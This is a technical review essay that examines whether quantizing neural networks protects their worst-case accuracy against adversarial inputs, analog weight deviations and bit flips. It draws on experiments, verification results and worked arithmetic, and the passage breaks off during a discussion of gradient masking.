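# Does quantization protect neural networks against worst-case loss of accuracy?

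## What quantization does and what worst-case accuracy means

A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights (numbers set during training), adds up the products and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. Training normally uses floating-point numbers of 32 or 16 bits, and a network that keeps them runs at full precision. Quantization replaces these numbers with the nearest values on a coarse grid, so that a weight or activation needs only eight bits, or four, or in the extreme case one. The quantized network uses less memory and energy, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

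Some researchers have argued that the coarser numbers quantization produces also make a network more robust. In *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, Yan, Hu and Shi (2022) searched for the most damaging small deviations in the weights of six quantized networks. The deviations they found reduced accuracy to below 10 per cent in all six networks and to almost zero in four. They concluded that quantization is not an effective way to improve a network's worst-case accuracy.

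Judging that conclusion takes some knowledge of how the rounding works, where faults enter the hardware, and what exactly "worst case" means.

### Rounding a network

The most common scheme, uniform quantization, spaces the grid values evenly. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, define it by a step size s, a bit width b and an integer z, the zero point, which stands for exactly zero:

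x_int = clamp( round(x / s) + z, 0, 2^b − 1 )

x̂ = s · (x_int − z)

The first line divides the number x by the step size, rounds to the nearest integer and adds the zero point. The clamp then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 2^b − 1 to 2^b − 1. The hardware stores the resulting integer, x_int. The second line computes x̂, the real number that x_int represents. For weights, engineers usually set z to 0 and use signed integers. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, which covers its software for running networks on small devices, follows this convention, with integer weights from −127 to 127.

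For the four weights 0.82, −0.41, 0.07 and −1.00, the smallest step size that covers them all is 1/127 (about 0.008) at 8 bits, where the integers run from −127 to 127. At 4 bits, where the integers run from −7 to 7, it is 1/7 (about 0.143).

| Weight | 8-bit integer | Value it stands for | 4-bit integer | Value it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 104 | 0.819 | 6 | 0.857 |
| −0.41 | −52 | −0.409 | −3 | −0.429 |
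| 0.07 | 9 | 0.071 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.00 | −127 | −1.000 | −7 | −1.000 |

If all four inputs equal 1, the weighted sum is −0.520 in full precision, still −0.520 at 8 bits (to three decimal places) and −0.571 at 4 bits. Rounding moves a weight within the grid's range by at most half a step, but at 4 bits that is enough to round the third weight to zero. The clamp moves numbers outside the range to its nearest end, which causes a different error called clipping. A larger step size widens the range and so reduces clipping, but it makes rounding coarser within the range.

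Most quantized networks are only partly quantized. A layer also adds a constant, the bias, to each sum, and common software keeps biases at 32 bits. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons: the products of 8-bit numbers are already summed in a 32-bit register to avoid overflow, and a rounded bias would shift every output that uses it in the same direction. Biases are also so few that shortening them would save almost no memory. This exception becomes important when somebody attacks the network by flipping bits.

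There are two ways to quantize a network. Post-training quantization rounds a network after training. It needs no labelled data, and at most a small sample of typical inputs (usually 500 to 1,000 images) to set the range of the activations. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Nagel and colleagues measured 76.07 per cent accuracy for the image classifier ResNet50 in full precision, 75.87 per cent with 8-bit weights and activations, and 75.15 per cent after cutting the weights to 4 bits. But MobileNetV2, a compact classifier, fell from 71.72 per cent to 0.12 per cent under plain 8-bit rounding, because its weights differ so much in size from channel to channel that no single step size suits them all. Rescaling neighbouring layers and absorbing large biases before rounding brought its accuracy back to 70.92 per cent. Careless rounding can therefore make a quantized network fail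 even when nobody has disturbed it.

Quantization-aware training includes the rounding in training, so that the weights adapt to it. Training relies on gradients, the slopes that describe how the error changes with each weight, but a rounding function's slope is zero between jumps and undefined at them. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which rounds in the forward calculation but computes gradients as if the slope were 1 inside the grid's range and 0 outside. With weights and activations both at 4 bits, ResNet18 trained this way reached 68.32 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, against 69.68 per cent in full precision.

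Such figures describe clean accuracy, the accuracy with no disturbance, and they can hide many changes in individual decisions. Kiseleva (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, rounded the weights of a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to 6 bits. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points, yet decisions changed on 5.3 per cent of unseen images and on 24.5 per cent of images close to a boundary between two classes. Images near a boundary are the ones that a small disturbance can push into another class. We can therefore learn little from clean accuracy about whether rounding has made a network easier or harder to disturb.

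Small devices use integers because floating-point arithmetic takes too much memory and computation. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory for the numbers by a factor of 4, and Nagel and colleagues estimate that it cuts the computation for multiplying matrices by a factor of 16. Google's *Post-training quantization* lists some hardware as integer-only, including 8-bit microcontrollers and the Edge TPU, an accelerator chip for small devices. A designer who has settled on such a chip cannot go back to full precision for safety, and can at most choose among bit widths and add other protection.

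### Multiplying inside the memory

Conventional chips use much of their energy moving weights from memory to the processor. Compute-in-memory avoids this by multiplying inputs by weights inside the memory that stores the weights. The central part is a crossbar, a grid of horizontal and vertical lines with a memory cell at every crossing. *Hardware-Aware Quantization for Accurate Memristor-Based Neural Networks* (Diware, Yaldagard and Bishnoi, 2025) describes a crossbar whose cells are memristors, which store a value as a conductance, or how easily current passes through the cell.

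Digital-to-analog converters at the edge of the grid turn the inputs into voltages on the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell equals voltage times conductance, which performs the multiplication. By Kirchhoff's law, the currents in a column add up, which performs the sum. Analog-to-digital converters at the end of the columns turn the currents back into digital numbers. For example, if one cell in a column has a conductance of 50 microsiemens and receives 0.2 volts, and another has 30 microsiemens and receives 0.1 volts, the column delivers 10 + 3 = 13 microamperes. If the first cell's conductance is actually 52 microsiemens, the column delivers 13.4 microamperes, and the rest of the chip uses that value without correcting it.

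One cell can rarely hold a whole weight, so designers split the weight across several. With two bits per cell, an 8-bit weight occupies four cells in adjacent columns, and digital circuits multiply the four column results by 1, 4, 16 and 64 before adding them. The same deviation causes an error 64 times as large in the cell holding the highest bits as in the cell holding the lowest.

Deviations of this kind are normal. In the memristors that Diware and colleagues describe, the conductance depends on a thin filament of missing oxygen atoms inside an oxide layer. The filament forms partly at random, and the thickness of the oxide varies with manufacture. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* that the values may also drift during operation, and that one cannot simply train a network once and copy its weights from one analog chip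 to the next. The difference between the weight a cell should hold and the one it does hold is called device variation. The standard countermeasure is write-verify, in which the cell is programmed and read repeatedly until its value lies within a set tolerance. This limits each deviation but does not remove it.

Quantization has a special role in these machines because analog-to-digital converters often take up to 60 per cent of an accelerator's energy and nearly 80 per cent of its area, according to *Efficient In-Memory Acceleration of Sparse Block Diagonal LLMs* (2025). *Analog or Digital In-memory Computing?* (Sun, Houshmand and Verhelst, 2024) gives formulas for how this depends on bit width. A column that sums 256 products needs an 8-bit converter if the inputs have 4 bits and a 12-bit converter if they have 8, and the 12-bit converter uses roughly twenty times the energy per conversion.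 There is therefore a strong commercial reason to quantize to few bits, whatever the effect on robustness.

Some compute-in-memory is digital. Logic gates beside the memory cells multiply and add bits, so the result is the same every time. Sun and colleagues found that digital designs generally pack more computation into a given area, while large analog arrays can be more energy-efficient on layers that fill them. A digital design has no conductances that could be slightly off, but its stored bits can flip. Some analog designs fall in between. They keep the weights as ordinary bits in static memory and use analog signals only for the addition, so noise enters through the sums and not through the weights.

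### Changed inputs, deviating weights and flipped bits

These machines can go wrong in several places, and evidence about one place does not carry over to another.

Researchers have studied changes to the input more than any other disturbance. An adversarial input has been altered slightly and deliberately to make the network err, while the network's weights stay the same. The perturbation bound sets how large the alteration may be. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the common bound for images, under which no pixel may change by more than some small ε.

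In the reverse case, the input is unaltered but the analog weights deviate. Nearly all the cells of the crossbar hold values slightly off target, each within the tolerance of the write-verify procedure.

A bit flip, a stored 0 becoming 1 or a stored 1 becoming 0, usually affects few weights but may change them enormously. In the 8-bit example, the weight 0.82 is stored as the integer 104. Flipping its lowest bit makes it 105, or 0.827. Flipping its highest bit, which carries the sign, makes it −24, or −0.189. At 4 bits the same weight is stored as 6, and flipping the highest bit makes it −2, or −0.286, so the coarser grid doesn't make the largest jump any smaller. In 32-bit floating point, one flip in the exponent can turn 0.82 into about 3 × 10^38. Integers therefore limit how much a single flip can change a weight, and Abumandour and colleagues report that quantization is widely considered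 resilient to random flips for this reason. But an attacker can also cause flips deliberately. Rowhammer is a fault in memory chips in which heavy access to some rows makes charge leak from nearby rows until bits there flip. An attacker running an ordinary program on the same machine can use it to target particular bits.

Input changes, weight deviations and bit flips differ in whether they occur before or after rounding. The network rounds each layer's activations after the input has changed, so a small enough change may be rounded away. Weight deviations and bit flips occur after the weights have been rounded, and no later step restores the weights to their rounded values, although rounding the activations may still remove part of the effect.

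### Average, percentile and worst-case accuracy

Write A(δ) for the share of test examples that a network gets right under a disturbance δ, and Δ for the set of disturbances that count as allowed. Then

worst-case accuracy = the minimum of A(δ) over all δ in Δ.

For analog weights, Δ contains every combination of deviations in which no weight moves by more than the perturbation bound. The same combination applies to the whole test set, because a chip's faulty weights don't change from image to image. For flipped bits, Δ might contain every choice of at most ten bits to flip. With changed inputs, the attacker can pick a new change for each image, so the minimum is taken separately for each image, and an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every allowed change.

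Average accuracy is the mean of A(δ) over random disturbances δ. Engineers estimate it by Monte Carlo simulation, testing many randomly disturbed copies of the network. They can use the same copies to estimate percentile accuracy. In *When Small Variations Become Big Failures*, Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) define this as the accuracy below which only the worst k per cent of copies fall. They recommend a small k, such as 1.

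In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 simulated chips, a network reaches 94 per cent accuracy on 900 chips, 90 per cent on 80, 60 per cent on 19 and 5 per cent on one. The average is 92.9 per cent, while percentile accuracy is 90 per cent at k = 5 and 60 per cent at k = 1. A second design that reaches exactly 90 per cent on all 1,000 chips would have a lower average, the same accuracy at k = 5 and a much higher accuracy at k = 1. Worst-case accuracy is at most 5 per cent for the first design and 90 per cent for the second. It could be far lower for either, because the 1,000 draws may have missed a worse combination of deviations.

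The worst case can be much worse than the typical one because errors in the weights can add up instead of cancelling. Suppose 100 weights are each off by 0.03, up or down with equal chance, and all inputs equal 1. In a random draw most of the errors cancel, and the sum is typically off by about 0.3. If all the errors have the same sign, it is off by 3. With 10,000 weights the two figures are 3 and 300, so the gap widens as networks grow, while the chance of drawing the worst combination at random falls to almost zero. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the general point with a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of catching a failure. Finding the worst case takes a directed search. For inputs, the standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the network's gradient in small steps and stays within the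 perturbation bound.

Which measure matters more depends partly on whether someone is choosing the errors. An attacker who changes inputs or flips bits through Rowhammer can search for the worst case and exploit it, but nobody chooses how a memristor deviates. Qin and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2022 study, accept that the extreme combinations of deviations may be exceedingly rare and treat percentile accuracy as a more practical target for engineers. That seems right for a manufacturer who can test chips before selling them, but less so where chips go untested and a single bad one could kill someone.

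### What it takes to show protection

Testing whether quantization protects worst-case accuracy requires comparing a quantized network with a full-precision one that has the same architecture, training and data, under the same disturbance. The quantized network's accuracy alone, whether high or low, does not show whether quantization helped, because the full-precision network might have done better or worse.

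Whether two networks face the same disturbance depends on how it is measured. In the worked example, a deviation of 0.03 is almost four steps on the 8-bit grid but a fifth of a step on the 4-bit grid. If an experimenter instead sets the deviation as a fixed fraction of the step size, it is about 18 times as large for the 4-bit network as for the 8-bit one, which could reverse the verdict. Bit flips raise a similar problem, because a network with 8-bit weights has a quarter as many weight bits as its 32-bit original, so an equal error rate per bit means a quarter as many flips.

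The attack must also be strong enough for both networks. Any attack gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because a better one might do more damage. If the attack works badly on the quantized network, that network will look better protected than it is. Quantization makes this mistake more likely because the staircase that hampers training also hampers attacks that follow gradients, a form of gradient masking. One check is a transfer attack, which uses damaging inputs made on one network against the other. If inputs made on the full-precision network hurt the quantized network more than a direct attack does, the direct attack was too weak.

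Rehman and Shafique (2026) made such a comparison on a small scale in *AERIAL*. They used PGD to attack EEGNet, a small network that sorts brain-wave recordings into four imagined movements, at full precision and at 8 bits, with identical data and settings. Clean accuracy was 57.39 per cent at full precision and 57.42 per cent after post-training quantization. Under attack, it fell to 22.83 and 22.57 per cent respectively. Attacks computed on the full-precision network and applied to the 8-bit one left it at 22.78 per cent, slightly higher than under direct attack, so masking does not explain the result. Quantization-aware training gave almost the same numbers, and a second network, less fragile under the same attack, also showed no benefit from 8 bits.

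In the same experiment, a version of EEGNet from which Rehman and Shafique had removed 70 per cent of the weights lost only two points under attack, from 25.96 per cent to 24.01. With four classes, guessing would achieve 25 per cent, so this network had hardly any accuracy to lose, and its small drop makes it look like the most robust of all. A study therefore has to report both clean and disturbed accuracy, and the networks it compares should start from about the same clean accuracy. Yan and colleagues reported both figures for each quantized network but did not test a full-precision network for comparison. Their experiment shows that quantized networks can collapse, but not whether they collapse more or less easily than the originals.

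## What can be proved about rounding and the worst case

Arithmetic alone can show where rounding removes a disturbance, where it cannot, and how large the disturbance can grow on its way to the output. This answers part of the question that Yan, Hu and Shi's experiment leaves open. For small networks, software can also prove that no allowed disturbance changes a given answer.

### When rounding removes a deviation

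Suppose a weight lies on the grid at s·k, where s is the step size and k an integer, and then deviates by d. Rounding it again gives

round( (s·k + d) / s ) = k + round(d / s),

which equals k whenever d is smaller than half a step. The deviation has vanished. With weights scaled to lie between −1 and 1, half a step is about 0.071 at 4 bits and 0.004 at 8 bits, so a deviation of 0.03 disappears on the coarser grid only. The 4-bit version of the weight 0.82 is 0.857. It drifts to 0.887 and rounds back to 0.857. The 8-bit version, 0.819, drifts to 0.849 and rounds to 0.850, which leaves the error slightly larger than before.

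This is the best argument that coarse numbers protect a network, and digital memory relies on the same effect. The voltage in a memory cell can drift, but the readout circuit still returns the correct 0 or 1 as long as the voltage stays on the right side of a threshold. However, rounding itself introduces an error of up to half a step, which is also the largest deviation it can absorb. At 4 bits, rounding moved the weight 0.82 by 0.037, more than the deviation of 0.03 that it absorbed. But a designer knows the rounding error in advance and can train the network to compensate for it, which is much harder with deviations that differ from chip to chip.

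An analog array loses the benefit, because nothing rounds the weight a second time. Each column delivers

Σ (w_j + d_j)·x_j = Σ w_j·x_j + Σ d_j·x_j,

and the converter at the end of the column rounds only the total. The four example weights are 6, −3, 0 and −7 sevenths at 4 bits, so with all inputs at 1 they add up to −4/7. If every cell reads 0.03 too high, the total is off by 0.12, or 0.84 of a step, and a converter with levels one seventh apart returns −3/7. Rounding each weight separately would have removed all four deviations. Rounding the sum turned them into an error of a full step.

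A chip could read each cell and round the value before multiplying, but it would then work like a conventional processor and lose the energy saving. Write-verify reads the cells one at a time, but only during programming.

The error term Σ d_j·x_j does not contain the bit width, so if the deviations have a fixed size and the inputs are the same, a column in a full-precision network has the same error as a column in a 4-bit one. Quantization can therefore help an analog array only indirectly, by rounding the activations afterwards or by changing how clearly the network separates its classes.

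### Rounding the activations

Integer hardware also adds first and rounds afterwards. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) gives layer equations in which the hardware computes the weighted sum with its bias, scales it, rounds it down to an integer and clamps the result to the allowed range. Rounding can remove a disturbance in the sum or enlarge it.

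With a step of 1 and rounding to the nearest integer, activations of 2.1 and 2.4 both become 2, which erases a difference of 0.3. Activations of 2.4 and 2.6 become 2 and 3, so a difference of 0.2 grows to 1. Suppose a value is equally likely to lie anywhere between two thresholds. If a second value differs from it by δ, which is smaller than the step s, a threshold separates the two with probability δ/s. Their difference after rounding is s if a threshold separates them and 0 otherwise, so it is still δ on average. The largest possible difference after rounding is δ rounded up to a whole number of steps, which is never less than δ. A proof therefore cannot show that rounding gives any protection unless it assumes something about where the activations lie.

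In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) measured both effects in a real network. They made adversarial versions of 128 CIFAR-10 images and compared the activations after the first convolutional layer with and without rounding to 3 bits. They measured the length of the difference between clean and disturbed activations, relative to the length of the clean ones. Rounding reduced this relative difference for the smallest input changes and increased it once the perturbation bound exceeded 3 of the 255 brightness levels. The measure squares the individual differences, so a few full-step jumps outweigh many small shifts. The reduction therefore suggests that, under weak attacks, most activations lay well away from a threshold. The differences also grew from layer to layer, and grew more with fewer bits, so Lin and colleagues developed a training method that limits the growth.

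### Worst sums and random sums

For a column with inputs x_j whose weights deviate by at most d, two formulas describe the error in the sum:

worst error = d · Σ |x_j|

standard deviation of a random error = (d / √3) · √( Σ x_j² )

The lower formula assumes that the deviations are independent and that each is equally likely to take any value between −d and d. With 1,000 inputs of size 1 and d = 0.03, the worst error is 30 and the standard deviation is about 0.55. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sums of independent bounded quantities, shows that the chance of an upward error of at least 15 is below one in 10^54.

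For a single column, the worst pattern is easy to write down because each deviation has the same sign as its input. Many networks use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so the inputs to their later layers are never negative. The pattern that raises one of these layers' sums the most is therefore the same for every image, with all the deviations positive. This means one faulty chip can push a sum in the same direction throughout a test set. With many columns and layers, the worst pattern is not obvious because raising one sum may offset the effect of raising another. Finding it takes a search like the one Yan, Hu and Shi ran.

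Coarse rounding can remove most small random errors while leaving the worst-case error largely intact. Suppose an 8-bit converter covers all sums from −1,000 to 1,000, in steps of about 7.8. A random error with a standard deviation of 0.55 changes the converter's output in only about 6 per cent of cases, while the worst error of 30 always changes it by three or four steps. A network could therefore look almost immune in random tests and still be exposed to the worst case. If the weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1, their sum has a standard deviation of about 18, little more than two steps, so using this converter to suppress random errors would also discard much of the signal.

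### How much margin rounding uses up

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. The margin m is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. Suppose quantization moves every score by at most η. The correct score then falls by at most η and its closest rival rises by at most η, so the new margin is at least

m − 2η.

Kiseleva states that a quantized classifier keeps the correct label if m is greater than 2η, where m is the margin between the correct label's score and the next highest score, and η is the most that quantization can change any score. For example, scores of 5.0 and 4.2 give a margin of 0.8, so the label can't change if η = 0.3. If η = 0.5, the scores could become 4.5 and 4.7, so the label could change, but it won't necessarily.

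The same reasoning applies if an attack or faulty weights can move the quantized network's scores by a further γ. The label is then certain to stay the same only if m exceeds 2(η + γ). By this reasoning, rounding can only reduce robustness, because it uses up margin that would otherwise be available against the disturbance. But the reasoning is cautious because it assumes that every score moves in the most harmful direction. A particular quantized network may also have larger margins than the original, especially after quantization-aware training.

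Rounding can move the boundaries between classes considerably without changing the labels a network gives to test images with large margins. In a small network for handwritten digits, Kiseleva found that rounding the weights to 8 bits changed no test labels, but did move the boundaries on a plane cut through the space of possible inputs. When the plane was divided into grid cells, about 43 per cent of the cells that contained a boundary before or after rounding contained one only before or only after.

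The margin condition requires a value for η, and testing a sample of inputs gives only a lower limit on it. *QEBVerif* (2022) describes a way to compute an interval that provably contains the quantization error for every input in a given region. When the researchers compared 4-bit and 8-bit versions of a network on 30 verification tasks, they saw signs that larger error intervals went with less robustness. They suspect "the fewer bits, the less robust", because coarse rounding can magnify a small change inside the network. This conjecture rests on few cases, but it agrees with Lin and colleagues' measurements.

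### Verifying a quantized network

Formal verification either proves that no successful attack exists within the perturbation bound or produces one. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) introduced the first verification method guaranteed to give a correct answer, if it has enough time, for networks with several bits per number. The method translates the network's integer arithmetic, including every rounding, into a logical formula and adds the condition that some input within the bound around a given image receives the wrong label. A solver then looks for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds give an adversarial input, and if it proves that there are none, the network is robust at that image.

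Giacobbe and colleagues first used a tiny artificial network to show that robustness can fall and then rise again as bit width increases. The network was robust around a certain input with one binary digit after the point, vulnerable with two, and robust again with three. Rounding can cause this because, for example, 5/16 becomes 1/2 with one digit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three. If the network's decision depends on whether that number exceeds 0.3, rounding to two digits gives a different answer from rounding to one or three.

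They then trained a network of 890 neurons on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and rounded it after training to between 6 and 10 bits. The perturbation bound was 1 brightness level out of 255 for some images and 2 for others. The table covers the 244 images for which they obtained a verdict at every precision. It also gives the share of images on which a proof about the full-precision network would have led to the wrong verdict about the quantized one.

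| Bits | Clean accuracy (%) | Worst-case accuracy (%) | Wrong verdict from the full-precision proof (%) | Median solver time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4 | 69.7 | 28.3 | 18 min |
| 7 | 91.8 | 86.5 | 8.2 | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | 92.2 | 88.9 | 3.3 | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | 94.3 | 91.4 | 0.8 | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | 95.5 | 91.4 | 0.8 | 8 h 58 min |
| Full precision | 94.7 | 91.4 | – | – |

The network, images and disturbance are the same at every precision, and the answers are exact, so gradient masking cannot distort them. Quantization gave no protection, since no bit width had a higher worst-case accuracy than full precision. It also did little harm to worst-case accuracy beyond the loss of clean accuracy. At 8 bits the quantized network lost 2.5 points of both clean and worst-case accuracy, and at 6 bits the two losses were nearly equal. The worst-case loss was clearly greater only at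 7 bits, by two points, or about five images. The overall figures rise with the number of bits, but individual images do not always follow this trend. Some were safe at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10, while others were vulnerable at 7 bits and safe at 8.

Giacobbe and colleagues also ran a gradient-based attack on the same images and compared the results with the exact answers. The attack found every vulnerable image at 10 bits and at full precision. At 7 bits it missed about a tenth of the vulnerable images, which made the 7-bit network look more robust than it was.

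In another test, a network predicted students' mathematics scores from personal details, and the solver searched for the largest change in the prediction when only the student's gender was changed. The average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points at every precision, but the proven limit on this worst-case change rose from 15 points at 10 bits to 22 at 6 bits.

### Why the proofs are hard to scale

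The main obstacle is solver time, shown in the table's last column. Giacobbe and colleagues also tried a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons. At 6 bits they proved it robust on 99 per cent of the tested images, but from 7 bits upwards the solver exceeded its 16-hour limit on every image.

Verification tools for full-precision networks rely on the fact that ReLU consists of two straight lines. Quantization turns ReLU into a staircase with a flat step for every grid value, which makes methods built on straight lines very inefficient. Verifying a real-valued ReLU network is NP-complete, which roughly means that a proposed attack is easy to check but may take exponentially long to find. Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks in general is PSPACE-hard, and computer scientists widely believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder still. However, the proof uses numbers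 whose bit widths grow exponentially, and conditions on the output that are more complex than a comparison of scores. On a network fixed at 8 bits, anyone can check a proposed adversarial input by running the network once, so the theorem does not show that ordinary 8-bit classifiers are harder to verify than full-precision ones.

Henzinger and colleagues made verification much faster by simplifying the formula before passing it to the solver. On a 6-bit MNIST network with 52,650 weights and biases, the median time per image fell from at least 2,798 seconds to 5. They reached a verdict on every image tested at a bound of 1 brightness level, but on only 56 per cent at a bound of 4. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothes instead of digits, the share fell from 87 to 41 per cent.

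Verifying the full-precision network is easier, but the table shows how often the result fails to carry over to the quantized network at low bit widths. A guarantee can fail even without quantization. Henzinger and colleagues cite work by Jia and Rinard, who found adversarial inputs for a network that a tool had verified as robust. The verification assumed exact real arithmetic, and tiny floating-point rounding errors were enough to break the guarantee.

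### Training networks so that proofs succeed

A different approach is to train the network so that a simple proof will work. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, did this for 8-bit networks. Their method replaces each number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it. If input j has midpoint μ_j and can vary by r_j either way, the weighted sum has

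midpoint = Σ w_j·μ_j + b, and variation = Σ |w_j|·r_j.

The variation is again a worst-case sum, this time with fixed weights and uncertain inputs. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the method can round the ends of each interval and still have valid limits. If the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, the network is certified at that image. Training pushes the weights towards values that meet this condition.

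When the intervals are too wide for the verifier to decide, it attacks the network with PGD. If the attack fails, the verifier splits the set of inputs in two and repeats the process on each half. A quantized network has only finitely many possible inputs, so the procedure must end with a proof or a successful attack. The experiments allowed 20 seconds per image. For CIFAR-10, Lechner and colleagues report what the intervals alone could certify under two settings of weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

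| Data | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified at 1 level (%) | Certified at 4 levels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.3 | 80.0 | 59.8 |
| CIFAR-10, stronger weight decay | 30.0 | 28.4 | 22.4 |
| CIFAR-10, weaker weight decay | 83.1 | 0 | 0 |

The earlier solver-based work had certified 53 per cent on MNIST and 36 per cent on Fashion-MNIST at 4 levels, so training for the proof made a large difference. On colour photographs, that training did not produce a usable network. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on worst-case accuracy, so a certified accuracy of zero means that none of the photographs has a guarantee, not that every one has a successful attack.

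Lechner and colleagues traced the failure to quantization itself. The intervals are wider than the range of values that occur, so their ends reach the limits of the quantization range, where clamping makes the gradient zero and training stops making progress. A full-precision ReLU has no upper limit, so it has this problem only at the lower end.

One of their theorems does favour quantization. For any set of one-dimensional data points that lie at least 2ε apart, some quantized network classifies every input within ε of each point correctly. They argue that real-valued networks with continuous activation functions cannot always match this, because their output cannot jump between two neighbourhoods that touch. The advantage applies only at the exact point where the neighbourhoods meet. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find one or that anything similar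 holds for photographs.

### Proofs about bit flips and deviating weights

The proofs so far have concerned changed inputs. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier for changes to stored bits. It checks whether flipping up to four bits in any one weight or bias can change the label of any input in a given set. The weights and biases are quantized, but the activations remain in floating point.

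Testing the flips one by one takes a lot of computation. There are 162 ways to flip one to four bits of an 8-bit number, so a network with 130,000 weights and biases has about 21 million possible attacks. Zhang and colleagues instead replace one weight at a time with a range that covers all its flipped values and follow that range through the network. Most weights pass this test immediately. For the rest, they solve an exact optimization problem, which either proves the network safe or finds a damaging flip.

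On MNIST networks with up to about 52,000 weights and biases, the verifier settled all 2,160 tasks. On two larger networks, with roughly 110,000 and 130,000 weights and biases, it settled 326 of 360 tasks and 306 of 360 tasks, taking at most an hour per task. Zhang and colleagues also ran it on networks with up to 6 million weights and biases, but checked only a sample of those weights and biases, so the rest have no guarantee.

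A single flipped bit could change the label in 69 of 120 tasks that used small 8-bit networks and undisturbed images. For another set of networks, which give collision-avoidance advice to unmanned aircraft, Zhang and colleagues chose 55 combinations of a network and a safety property that held before any bits flipped. They tested each with up to one, two and four flips. Of these 165 tasks, they proved 14 safe, found damaging flips in 133 and could not settle the other 18. Yet on average at least 98 per cent of the weights and biases in these networks were provably harmless to flip, so a random flip would usually have no effect, but an attacker could choose one of the few that do harm.

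These guarantees cover faults in one weight or bias at a time. Allowing faults in any two would give the network with 130,000 parameters about 8.4 billion pairs to check. On an analog array, nearly all the weights deviate at once. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier method that certifies single inputs against such deviations when they are bounded, but its intervals widen quickly. In the example with 1,000 inputs, deviations of 0.03 leave each sum uncertain by 30 in either direction. If 1,000 such sums feed the next layer through weights with an average size of 0.03, the uncertainty there is 900 before counting that layer's own deviations. Clamping the activations would stop the growth, but the intervals would still cover most of the allowed range. The proof then fails even if no damaging combination of deviations exists.

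## Adversarial inputs in simulation, and protection that came from weak attacks

When a network is too large for exact verification, researchers attack it and measure how much accuracy remains. In the first such experiments on quantized networks, so much accuracy remained that quantization seemed to protect them. Over the next five years, better attacks removed most of that apparent protection.

### The claim for binary networks

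Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, tested networks whose hidden layers used only −1 and 1 for weights and activations. They had two reasons to expect protection. First, a leading explanation of adversarial inputs was that neural networks are too close to linear, so many tiny changes with the right signs add up to a large change in the output. Binary networks are much less linear. Second, binary networks are hard to train using gradients, which suggested that they would also be hard to attack using gradients.

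Their simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full perturbation bound in whichever direction raises the error. For the transfer attack, they trained a small substitute network to imitate the target's outputs, attacked the substitute in one step, and gave the resulting images to the target. The table shows the largest networks they trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), with a bound of 30 per cent of the brightness range.

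| Network | No attack (%) | Direct one-step attack (%) | Transfer attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 98.9 | 17 | 73 |
| Binary | 97.7 | 78 | 39 |
| Binary with scaling factor | 98.8 | 16 | 54 |

The plain binary network did far better than the full-precision one under direct attack, but much worse under transfer attack. The transfer attack also hurt the binary network more than the direct attack did, which is a sign of gradient masking. The network in the last row was also binary, but it had a small learned factor that shrank the activations in its hidden layers, and it had no advantage over the full-precision network under direct attack. If the binary values themselves had been protecting the plain network, a change of scale should not have made so much difference.

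Galloway and colleagues also used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches over many steps for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. After 100 steps, nearly all the full-precision networks had zero accuracy, while the largest plain binary network still had 22 per cent. A smaller network that randomly rounded the weights of one layer each time it ran had 71 per cent. This rounding gave the attack a slightly different network at every step. After 1,000 steps, the network's accuracy fell to 38 per cent, so 100 steps had been far too few to measure its robustness. Lin and colleagues later objected that random rounding needs a hardware random number generator and makes gradients misleading without removing the damaging inputs.

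The 2017 study is best known for a more modest claim, that binary networks offer "in the worst case, performance that is on par with full-precision models". "Worst case" seems to mean the least favourable experiment, not the lowest accuracy over all allowed changes to the input. The best evidence for the claim comes from networks trained on PGD attacks. Under the one-step attack at the same bound, the largest scaled binary network kept 85.6 per cent accuracy and its full-precision counterpart 85 per cent. With a quarter as many filters per layer, the figures were 67 and 80 per cent, so parity depended on network size. The attack in this test was also weaker than the one used in training.

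### How a staircase hides the gradient

Galloway and colleagues suspected that jumps in the rounding function and oversized output scores both masked gradients in their plain binary networks.

The effect of the jumps follows from the chain rule. Let a be an activation before rounding, q the same activation after rounding, x a pixel and L the error that the attacker wants to raise. Then

∂L/∂x = (∂L/∂q) · (∂q/∂a) · (∂a/∂x).

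The derivative of the rounding function, ∂q/∂a, is either zero or undefined. Where it is zero, the chain-rule product is also zero, so the attack can't use the gradient to determine which way to change the pixel.

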